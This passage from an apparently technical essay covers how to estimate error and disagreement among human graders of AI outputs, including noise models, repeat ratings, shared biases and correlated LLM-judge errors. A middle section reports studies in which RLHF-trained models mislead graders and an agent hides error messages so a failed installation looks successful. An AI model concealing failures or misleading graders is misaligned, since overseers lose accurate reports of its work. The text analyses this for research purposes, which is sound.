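If r is 0.85 and the model gives each output in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one, the label has an 85% chance of being right. That chance rises to 98% if the model gives the labelled winner a 90% chance of being better, and falls to 39% if the model gives it only a 10% chance.

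There is a proof that r approaches the true reliability, but it assumes the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 90% chance of being better are better 90% of the time. Checking this requires an answer key. Without one, the model's probabilities can only be compared with the labels, which contain the errors being estimated.

The labels alone can't show whether the grader makes mistakes or the model is overconfident. A label agrees with the predicted winner with probability rp + (1 − r)(1 − p), which is 78% if r is 0.85 and p is 0.9. It is also 78% if the labels are never wrong and the model should have been only 78% sure. More pairs of the same kind won't show which explanation is correct.

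They can set an upper limit on the flip rate, though. If graders flip every verdict with the same probability, no model can predict their labels with accuracy above 1 minus the flip rate. So if a model predicts new labels with 97% accuracy on some large group of pairs, the flip rate is at most 3%. This limit doesn't cover errors that occur mainly on close calls, because such errors are rare on the pairs with the most predictable labels.

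## Telling slips from lasting differences of judgement

A low β doesn't show why a grader disagrees with the fitted ranking. One grader may have a lasting preference that most others don't share, such as for short answers, and would give the same verdicts if asked again a week later. Another may find two answers equally good and pick one at random.

Developers would want to treat slips and lasting differences differently, because collecting more verdicts averages out random slips, but averaging over two groups with opposite tastes can misrepresent both. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how such averaging goes wrong. Suppose 70% of graders prefer answer 1 by a quality gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer answer 2 by a gap of 5. Answer 1 gets 51% of the votes, so a single softmax model puts it slightly ahead, but the average gap across graders favours answer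 2 by 0.8. Under some simplifying assumptions, they also prove that the standard fit gives the most weight to people whose choices are hardest to predict, and so the least to people with firm views.

### What single verdicts leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much forced choices reveal when nobody can link a verdict to the grader's other verdicts. Score a verdict +1 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 2. Their model describes each pair of answers with three numbers:

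- μ is the average score over all graders. A 70–30 vote gives μ = 0.4.
- τ measures lasting disagreement. Each grader has a personal average, which is the mean score they would give if they judged the pair many times, and τ is the variance of those averages across graders. It is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half the graders always choose answer 1 and half always choose answer 2.
- α is the share of occasions on which a grader has no preference and has to flip a coin.

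The votes determine μ. The theorem is that they say nothing more about the other two than

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

An even split could therefore arise in three very different situations. Each grader might have a fleeting preference that is equally likely to favour either answer (τ and α both 0). The graders might form two equal camps that never change their minds (τ = 1). Or no grader might have any preference (α = 1).

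An uneven vote is ambiguous too. With a 70–30 split, every grader might choose answer 1 seven times in ten. Or 70% might always choose it and 30% never, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% might firmly prefer answer 1 while the other 60% choose at random and split evenly. Adding a thousand graders would make the estimate of 70% more precise, but all three explanations would still fit.

The theorem deals with one pair at a time. If we know who gave each verdict, comparing verdicts across pairs can reveal some camps, since noise wouldn't make the same four people choose the shorter answer every time. But a lasting view that affects only one pair, such as a physician's belief about one drug, would still look like a slip.

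### Asking the same grader twice

Repeating items fills much of the gap. The product of two scores is 1 when the verdicts match and −1 when they don't, so a disagreement rate equals (1 − average product)/2. For two different graders, the average product is μ². For one grader judging the same pair twice, it is the average of the squared personal averages, which is μ² + τ. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

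disagreement between two graders − disagreement of a grader with themselves = τ/2.

The same relation holds for averages over a batch of items. Suppose two graders disagree on 27% of items, and a grader who judges the same item twice gives a different verdict 15% of the time. The difference is 12 percentage points, so the average τ is 0.24.

The 15% also gives a slip rate, which is how often a grader departs from their own usual verdict. If the chance of a slip, ε, is the same everywhere, then 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.15 and ε is about 0.08. Applying the constant-error formula to the 27% gives 0.16, twice as much. If slips are concentrated on certain items, the slip rate rises above 8%, to at most 15%. With ε at 0.08, two graders who never slipped would still disagree on about 17% of items.

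The 16% is still the relevant figure if "right" means the majority view, but the 8% is closer if it means what the grader would decide on reflection. Having graders judge the same items again can't establish which group is factually correct.

These estimates need a fair amount of data. With 300 comparisons between graders and 300 repeats, the 95% range for τ in this example runs from about 0.11 to 0.37. Estimating τ for a single pair of answers takes far more. The guarantee in Saravanan and colleagues' paper requires about 15,000 repeats to tell reliably whether one pair's τ is above or below a threshold 0.1 away. That bound is conservative, but few projects could collect even 150 repeats for every pair.

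τ can be positive even when graders don't hold opposing views. Suppose everyone leans towards answer 1, but half the graders choose it 95% of the time and the other half only 55%. Then τ is 0.16, purely because some graders are more consistent than others. Graders may also have read the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one grader takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, though each could be applying their own reading consistently. Clearer instructions might remove that kind of disagreement, but they wouldn't remove disagreement that comes from different values.

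### Letting graders say they have no preference

Graders who have no preference but must choose will pick at random, so their two answers to a repeated item will differ half the time. An estimate based on repeats alone therefore counts indifference as slips. If graders in the example have no preference on 15% of items, random choices account for 7.5 of the 15 points of self-disagreement. The other 7.5 points come from the remaining 85% of items, where the slip rate is about 5%.

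An option to abstain measures α directly, as the share of graders who use it. It can't separate random slips from lasting disagreement, so one needs repeats as well. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs of answers with identical vote splits but different causes: mostly noise, lasting disagreement or indifference. A method given only forced choices did little better than guessing the cause. Adding repeats identified lasting disagreement but confused indifference with noise, while adding abstention alone identified indifference but confused noise with lasting disagreement. With both, the method could identify all three causes. The data came from the same model that the method assumes, so this checks the mathematics but doesn't show how real graders behave.

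Graders who have no preference may not choose at random. One who always clicks the left-hand answer in such cases will look perfectly consistent if the answers appear in the same order the second time, and will reverse every such verdict if the order is swapped. Randomizing the order each time makes these verdicts equally likely to go either way. Graders also differ in how readily they declare a tie, as the experts judging aesthetic quality did, so some ties will hide a preference and some choices will still be guesses.

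### The true-and-error model

Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments on risky choices. A person takes a sure $45 over a coin flip for $100, then picks the coin flip when the question comes up again. Either the preference has changed or one of the two answers was a slip. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators developed the true-and-error model for such data. Each person has a true preference, and for each choice problem there is a probability ε, below one half, of answering against it. If a share h of people truly prefer option A, then

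- the share who choose A both times is h(1 − ε)² + (1 − h)ε²
- the share who switch is 2ε(1 − ε), whatever h is.

Suppose 60% choose A twice, 25% choose B twice and 15% switch. The 15% switching rate gives an ε of about 0.08, and the first equation then gives an h of 0.71. The model also predicts that as many people switch from A to B as from B to A. If most switches go one way, something has changed between the two occasions. For example, pass/fail graders might have become stricter.

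Birnbaum used the model to test theories of decision-making. Some people appear to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is inconsistent with most of these theories. If slips cause these cycles, the same person should rarely produce the same cycle twice. Researchers could run the same test on graders who compare three AI answers.

The basic model assumes that all graders have the same error rate on a given problem. The formula for τ doesn't need that assumption, but both methods assume that a grader's second verdict is independent of the first, given the grader's real view.

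The main objection to measuring slips with repeated pairs is that graders remember their earlier verdicts. A grader who recognises a pair and repeats the earlier verdict to be consistent will seem to slip less often than they do. In the running example, suppose graders copy their first answer on a third of the repeats. Without copying, self-disagreement would have been 22.5% instead of 15%. The slip rate would then be 13%, and τ would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, so most of the apparent lasting disagreement would have come from memory.

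A project can reduce the effect of memory by waiting longer, mixing the repeats in with new items and swapping the order of the answers. But during a long wait graders may really change their minds, and the calculation will count that as slipping. Birnbaum's studies repeat choices both within a session and across sessions. They treat switches within a session as errors and any extra switching between sessions as changes of preference. Items repeated within a session are the easiest to remember, so this design needs plenty of other questions in between.

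### How consistent graders of AI outputs are

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts for which the same person had given scores. In PRISM, people from many countries scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. To find the pairs, they used software that measures similarity of meaning, with a threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

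Neither percentage measures how often people slip. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. Someone who gives two different replies different scores may be judging both correctly. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same reply from the same model more than once. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to express. But they selected these cases for being inconsistent, so, as they acknowledge, the cases can't show how often people are inconsistent on exact repeats. PRISM's participants also scored several replies side by side in the opening turn of a conversation, so the same greeting could get a lower score next to better replies.

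The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This fits an overall rate of 20% only if participants with many pairs were much more consistent, or if the median excludes participants who were never inconsistent.

The PluriHarms result comes from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On those, 71% of the 281 pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0. In the remaining four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to be rated more harmful than the other. About two-thirds of the 240 "inconsistencies" seem to come from these four pairs.

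Even a large difference in scores may not change the verdict, since a reply that gets 80 one day and 100 the next would probably pass both times. This makes it hard to convert either study's figures into the self-disagreement rate used in the formula for τ.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Slips equally likely in either direction would not produce this pattern. Part of it may come from the scale itself, however, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

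*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small but cleaner test. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. Slips should be more common in close calls, as they were here, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

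If the other 24 cases were all reversals, the slip rate would be at least 20%. Some may have been switches to "about the same", which the count doesn't separate from reversals. The participants were judging answers to their own questions by their own standards, so differences between people can't explain the changes. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so the study has no figure for agreement between graders to compare with the 68%. It wouldn't make sense to borrow one from another task. For example, using the roughly 71% agreement between GDPval's experts would make τ negative.

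Graders in another study seem to have disagreed for more lasting reasons. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Each person's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between people was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. We would expect this if people had settled but different ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning. It is less clear whether the same holds for judgments of quality.

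### When more than one rating is acceptable

A grader can also have a settled view that two verdicts are both reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues model this possibility. For a yes/no question, a grader's stable response set (the options they would consistently endorse when careful) can be "yes" only, "no" only, or both. In the model, each rating then results from two steps.

1. The grader may make an error and end up with a different set from the stable one. A table, E, gives the probability of every such change.
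2. If the resulting set contains both options, the grader has to pick one. A second table, F, gives the probability of each pick.

If θ lists the share of graders with each stable set, the shares of "yes" and "no" ratings are F × E × θ.

Suppose 50% of graders accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", 30% accept either, and nobody makes an error. If the people who accept either say "yes" 80% of the time, 74% of all ratings will be "yes". If they say "yes" 20% of the time, the figure drops to 56%, although nobody's views have changed. In the first case, two graders disagree 38% of the time. Pairs in which each grader would reject the other's answer account for 20 of those 38 percentage points. The other 18 come from pairs in which at least one grader would have accepted either answer.

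Errors shift the ratings further. If graders end up with the wrong set 10% of the time, split evenly between the two other sets, the 74% becomes 72%. With only the ratings, nobody could tell this drop from one caused by a small difference in how undecided graders choose.

The model assumes that, on a given item, everyone with the same stable set has the same chance of making each error. It also assumes that everyone left with both options picks "yes" at the same rate. A grader who habitually says "no" when in doubt violates the second assumption. Working back from ratings to stable views also requires knowing the probabilities in both tables. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if graders never err, forced choices can't in general reveal the stable sets. Adding a "maybe" option solves this part of the problem, provided graders use it whenever they consider both answers reasonable. Estimating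 the errors still requires other data, such as repeat ratings.

This also affects the choice of LLM judges. The published version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice human ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

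### Legitimate variation and plain mistakes

Some researchers think that much of the disagreement between graders is legitimate. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is a reasonable answer for Malaysia as a whole, which was formed that year. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to prompts on locally contested subjects. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses won majority approval. Forcing graders to pick a single best response would have created disagreements between people who found the same responses acceptable.

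The 79% is weaker evidence for shared cultural viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but evidence of coherent viewpoints has to come from the reasons participants wrote down. Nobody judged the same response twice, so we can't tell from the study how many judgments were slips.

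Graders sometimes accept a verdict that differs from their own. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators labelled AI conversations for social bias, and their majority label matched an LLM judge's 79% of the time. The annotators then reviewed the cases where their label had differed from the judge's. Counting the judge's labels they now found acceptable as matches raised the figure to 97%. They saw the judge's reasons before deciding, which may have persuaded them. It is also unclear whether they thought both labels were reasonable or had decided that their own was wrong.

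The sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed come from VariErr NLI, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues published in 2024 to separate errors from legitimate variation in labels. The labellers later reviewed their 1,933 explanations, and the dataset uses that review to sort the labels. A label counts as an error if the labeller who gave it no longer accepts any of their own explanations for it. If they still accept at least one, the label counts as legitimate variation, even when the other three labellers reject it.

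Some labels were mistakes by this standard. In Chew and colleagues' estimates, these mistakes were less than half as common as departures from the consensus, so many of those departures were probably views that people stood by. The difference between the two rates isn't a reliable measure of lasting disagreement, because people may also retract labels that agreed with the consensus.

The method has two weaknesses as a test for mistakes. The second round wasn't a blind repeat, so people could recognise their own explanations and defend them, or change their minds after reading someone else's. People can also stand by a wrong label, as the four physicians with the outdated dose would, and the method would then record legitimate variation on a question with one right answer.

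## Mistakes that graders share

The four physicians who remember an outdated maximum dose agree with each other, and they would give the same grade if asked again next week. Comparing graders or repeating items doesn't expose mistakes like this, so they can raise the true error rate without changing any of the estimates so far.

### Why agreement stays the same

In the constant-error model, every grader errs at rate e. Suppose that on a share c of the items something misleads all the graders, so that they lean towards the wrong output as strongly as they lean towards the right one elsewhere. On those items each grader errs with probability 1 − e. Two graders still agree with probability e² + (1 − e)², because swapping e and 1 − e leaves the sum unchanged. The agreement rate is therefore the same as before, but the true error rate is

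(1 − c)e + c(1 − e) = e + c(1 − 2e).

With 73% agreement, the estimated error rate e is 0.16. If 10% of the items mislead everyone, the true error rate is 0.16 + 0.10 × 0.68, or about 0.23. Each further percentage point of misleading items adds about 0.7 percentage points to the true error rate, which reaches 84% if every item is misleading. To rule this problem out, we would have to assume that graders beat chance on every item, not just on average, since graders in the 10% example still do much better than chance overall.

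*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses the example of a well-known psychology question that leads most people to the same mistake. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 85% of graders made this mistake, two of them would agree 74.5% of the time, and the constant-error formula would put their error rate at 15%.

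Adding graders doesn't help detect shared mistakes. The fraction of three-to-one splits narrowed the range of error rates earlier, but it depends only on how strongly graders favor one answer, not on whether that answer is correct.

In the softmax model, a shared bias becomes part of the fitted quality. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1, but graders overrate the long one by 1.5 because of its length. They then perceive the long answer as better by 0.5, so with β at 1 they choose it 62% of the time, and the fitted model ranks it higher. The bias doesn't lower the fitted β, because β measures how consistently graders follow the fitted quality, and these graders follow it as consistently as unbiased ones would follow the true quality. Checking chains of comparisons doesn't reveal the bias either. If each answer gets a fixed bonus for its length, the perceived gaps between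 A and B and between B and C still add up to the gap between A and C.

A bias that affects graders only some of the time can still survive averaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change what graders reward. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and reports no measured effect. Suppose an accurate answer is better than a warm, reassuring one, and rested graders choose it 60% of the time but strained graders only 31%. If half the verdicts come from strained graders, the warm answer wins 55% of the votes, and collecting more votes only makes that result look more certain. The effect of strain would average out only if it pushed graders in different directions.

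### What people want and how they err

The problem also arises outside the softmax model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a "planner", a rule that turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

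Suppose graders always choose the longer of two answers. They might want long answers and choose perfectly, want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or not care and choose the longer one out of habit. All three explanations predict the same verdicts, and for anything the graders might want, one can construct a way of choosing that leads to those verdicts. More data can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

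When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The mirror-image solutions of the earlier models are an example. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour.

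They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. If the conjecture were wrong, the sensible explanation would be about as simple as the habit one, and we still couldn't use simplicity to distinguish it from the habit explanation or from its own reverse.

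*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the argument by saying that wants and planner together contain more information than the behaviour does. The missing information has to come from somewhere else. Someone who knows both the planner and the behaviour can usually work out the wants. In the length example, a developer who somehow knew that graders overrate the long answer by 1.5 could subtract that from the fitted gap and recover the short answer's true lead of 1.

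Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra information "normative assumptions" and hope that a few modest ones will be enough. The softmax model with a positive β is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it treats every departure from the best choice as noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that if a bias repeatedly stops people from choosing an option they prefer, anyone using such a model will infer that they don't prefer it. Their alternative model includes false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. They estimate these together with the preferences, though a few observed choices often fit several combinations of beliefs, biases and preferences.

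*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare learners that knew which kind of bias a simulated person had with learners that always assumed softmax choices. Wrongly assuming softmax choices did far more damage than the biases did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and so walked to a small reward nearby. The softmax learner concluded that the large reward further away couldn't be worth much more.

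Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour, such as in the assumed form of the bias, can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but this takes a specially constructed bias. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of graders reliably gives a better estimate of what they value. In the length example, a developer who thinks the bonus is 1.4 instead of 1.5 gets every such gap wrong by 0.1, which changes the ranking only of answers that were nearly tied.

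In grading, the original argument applies most fully to matters of preference, such as how long an answer should be, because nobody can look up the right answer. A dose or a calculation has a right answer that someone can look up and that doesn't depend on what graders want.

### Evidence from human graders

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark the errors. People marked fewer factual errors in more assertive responses. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Graders who share this reaction to a confident tone will tend to miss the same errors.

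Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes such errors more common. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct. The outputs were either answers to questions about a long passage or solutions to programming problems, and the researchers had answer keys for both. After the training, the models' outputs convinced participants more often but weren't correct more often. The rate at which participants accepted wrong outputs rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

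These figures are averages, so we can't tell from them how many outputs fooled most participants. They do show errors moving in one direction, which the constant-error formula doesn't account for. If graders become more willing to accept everything, they may even agree more often as their error rate rises. The models were much weaker than current ones and the participants had little time, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in today's grading projects.

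Graders can also share a preference for responses that agree with the user, which is a mistake when the user is wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, whose analysis of existing preference data found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

Researchers who have an answer key can measure human error directly. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) report how three people's toxicity labels for 1,000 responses compared with labels settled by experts. Each person was wrong on 14–16% of the responses and missed 14–21% of the toxic ones. But these individual error rates don't show whether the three were wrong on the same responses, and an estimate based on agreement depends on that.

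### Modelling what the grader believes

Graders often see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) changes the softmax model to allow for this. In the changed model, a grader sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and compares outputs by their average quality across the possibilities. An output that only looks good gets a high score because the grader believes it probably is good.

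Two AI agents each try to install a piece of software. The first fails but hides the error messages, so its log looks clean. The second succeeds, but its log contains an error that it later fixed. Graders believe there is an 80% chance that an agent with a clean log succeeded, and a 60% chance that an agent with an error in its log did. If success is worth 2 and failure −2, they value the first agent's work at 1.2 and the second's at 0.4. With β at 1, they choose the failed installation 69% of the time.

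Under the ordinary softmax model, the graders' choices imply that the first agent did better by 0.8. Under the belief model, the same choices show how much the graders value success. Their believed chance of success differs by 20 percentage points between the two logs, so a perceived gap of 0.8 means that success is worth 4 more than failure. A developer who can see the hidden messages then knows that the second agent's work was better by 4, even though the graders preferred the first.

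The calculation works only if the developer knows what graders believe. If graders gave the clean log a 90% chance of success, the same gap of 0.8 would mean success was worth only 2.7 more than failure. Knowing the beliefs isn't always enough. If every log left graders with the same estimate of the chance of success, the developer could learn nothing from their choices about the value of success. Lang and colleagues find cases where the developer can work out the values from the feedback and realistic ones where the developer can't. They also prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary training on such feedback rewards agents for hiding problems or spending effort on looking good.

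In a 2025 paper, Lang and Patrick Forré relax the requirement to know the beliefs exactly and suggest using AI models to help represent them. Either way, the information about beliefs comes from outside the verdicts.

### How correlated errors change the estimate

Shared mistakes make errors correlated. Write φ for the correlation between two graders' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If both err at rate e, then

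A = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ).

The same 73% agreement therefore fits very different error rates.

| Correlation between errors, φ | Error rate at 73% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 34% |

Graders' errors can correlate simply because some items are harder than others. If graders are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every item, 73% agreement allows error rates up to 27%, at which the correlation between two graders' errors (φ) is about 0.32. A higher correlation would require some items on which graders are more likely to be wrong than right.

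One can measure φ only with an answer key, and the clearest measurements concern LLM judges, not people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

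9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Averaging the nine models' votes reduces random error only about as much as averaging two independent votes would. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would reduce it only about as much as 2.6 independent votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but would have all been wrong on fewer than one if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of pairs, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns were predicted to be right on 94%. That prediction allowed for difficulty by sorting the pairs into three groups according to how much the people disagreed. Human disagreement is a rough measure of difficulty, since a pair can be easy for people and hard for language models, but sorting the pairs into ten groups still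 left most of the gap unexplained.

Because the human majority defines the right answer, the study can't detect a mistake that most people make. Some of the models' "errors" may be cases where the models were right, or where the sentences allow two readings. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and concludes that people's errors are less correlated than the models'. This comparison favours people, because mistakes that most of them share count as correct. The finding about the models is better supported, since a separate test on 1,000 pairs of AI answers used a fixed answer key instead of a human vote and gave almost the same result, 2.0 votes.

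The toxicity data also contain labels from three language models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, about three times the 4.5% expected from their separate miss rates if their errors were independent. Part of the excess is probably because some toxicity is harder to spot. These are old models. Neither study gives a value of φ for people who grade AI outputs.

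### What dependence does to latent-class models

Dawid and Skene's model is a latent-class model, meaning that each item belongs to a hidden class, such as "deserves a pass". When graders share mistakes, the model can find the wrong classes.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are good and 200 are bad, but 50 of the bad ones are fluent enough to look good to every grader. Each grader independently fails 5% of the outputs that look good and passes 10% of those that look bad. Fitting the model then gives one class of 850 outputs and another of 150, and an estimate that graders wrongly pass 10% of bad outputs. The true figure is 31%, because graders pass 95% of the 50 fluent ones. The model fits the data perfectly however many graders there are, because the verdicts do fall into two classes, one for outputs that look good and one for outputs that look bad.

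Other kinds of dependence are visible in the data. If two graders out of five trained together and picked up the same habits, they will agree with each other more often than the model predicts. Researchers have extended latent-class models to allow for such patterns, but they have to choose which pattern to assume. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, found that a wrong choice can bias the estimated error rates. With only a few tests per patient, models with different patterns may also fit the data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the error rates are right. Their paper is about medical tests, but a grading project with three or four graders per item has the same problem.

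Dependence also makes Dawid and Skene's method worse at picking the right labels, because weighting the judges differently can't correct an error that they all make. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote, and on another of the datasets it did slightly better than the vote. Even weighting each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers hardly improved on the vote.

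### Bounds without independence

One can drop the assumption that graders err independently, without guessing how their errors are related, and accept a range instead of a single estimate. Chen and colleagues do this for the share of items that truly belong to a category, such as the share of responses that are toxic. They developed the method for LLM labels, but the same mathematics applies to human labels.

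Without further information, the share of toxic responses could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the labels might have nothing to do with toxicity. Assuming that labellers flag toxic responses at least as often as harmless ones doesn't narrow this range, because they might still flag both equally often.

What narrows it is outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose a labeller flags a share m of all responses, catches at least a share a of the toxic ones and clears at least a share b of the harmless ones. The true share of toxic responses, θ, then satisfies

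(m + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a.

The upper limit holds because the labeller flagged at least aθ of all responses, and the lower limit because it flagged at most a share 1 − b of the harmless ones. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and cleared 87.1% of the others, which puts θ between 50% and 71%. The experts' figure was 65%. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to 47–74%.

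Chen and colleagues also show that recording which grader gave each label can narrow the range. Separate records for the three language models gave a range of 50–71%. With only the total number of flags per response, the range would have been 35–73%, nearly twice as wide.

The same approach gives a range for graders' error rate. At 73% agreement, splits between two graders contribute 13.5 points to their average error rate, as before. On the items where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they are both wrong on a share g of those items, the average error rate is

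e = 0.135 + 0.73g.

The constant-error model assumes independence, which makes g 3.5%. In the example where 10% of the items mislead everyone, g is about 13%. Without any assumptions, g could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. But if a check against known answers established that agreed verdicts are right at least 90% of the time, the error rate would be between 13.5% and 20.8%, however the graders' errors are related.

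### Lowering β where a bias is likely

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a way to train on verdicts that contain shared mistakes. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, a comparison with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. D depends on the answer the grader chose, so a grader who avoids a tempting mistake keeps a high β.

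The main test used questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers generated the preference labels themselves instead of using human graders, and made the biased answer win three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and then a language model on its scores. This training raised the language model's rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 67.6%. With a fixed β, the rate was only about 1.7%.

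No fixed β could have worked here, because three out of four labels favour the biased answer and giving them all the same β doesn't change which answer is ahead. The correct answer comes out ahead only if the correct labels get a β more than three times as high as the biased ones. When five out of six labels were biased, the ratio had to exceed five, which probably helps explain why the success rate fell to 53.5%.

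The graders' verdicts alone would have led to the biased answer, so all the information that reverses the majority comes from the detector. Two steps in setting up the method also required known answers. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the detector's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed those scores. They then chose k and t by how well the method separated correct from biased answers on a validation set.

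The method also doesn't measure how often graders err. Averaging D over all comparisons would give an estimate of how many verdicts reflect a bias, but that estimate would be only as good as the detector. For the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. According to the paper, language models tend to pick up human biases during training, so a detector may well be weakest on the mistakes that most people make.

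## Checking an estimate against known answers

A model fitted to an agreement rate also predicts other patterns in the verdicts. Comparing these predictions with the data can show that the model is wrong, even without an answer key. But the comparison can't confirm the estimated error rate, because mistakes that graders share can leave all the patterns unchanged. Confirming it requires the right answers to at least some of the items.

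### Splits among four graders

With two options, testing a model this way requires at least four graders. TripScore's three-way check showed that three aren't enough. The table shows how four graders would split under three models that all have a 73% agreement rate. In the last row's model, graders judge some items perfectly and guess at random on the rest.

| Model | Error rate | All four agree | Three to one | Two to two |
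|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 16% | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Normal gaps and noise | 20% | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| Perfect or coin flip | 27% | 53% | 27% | 20% |

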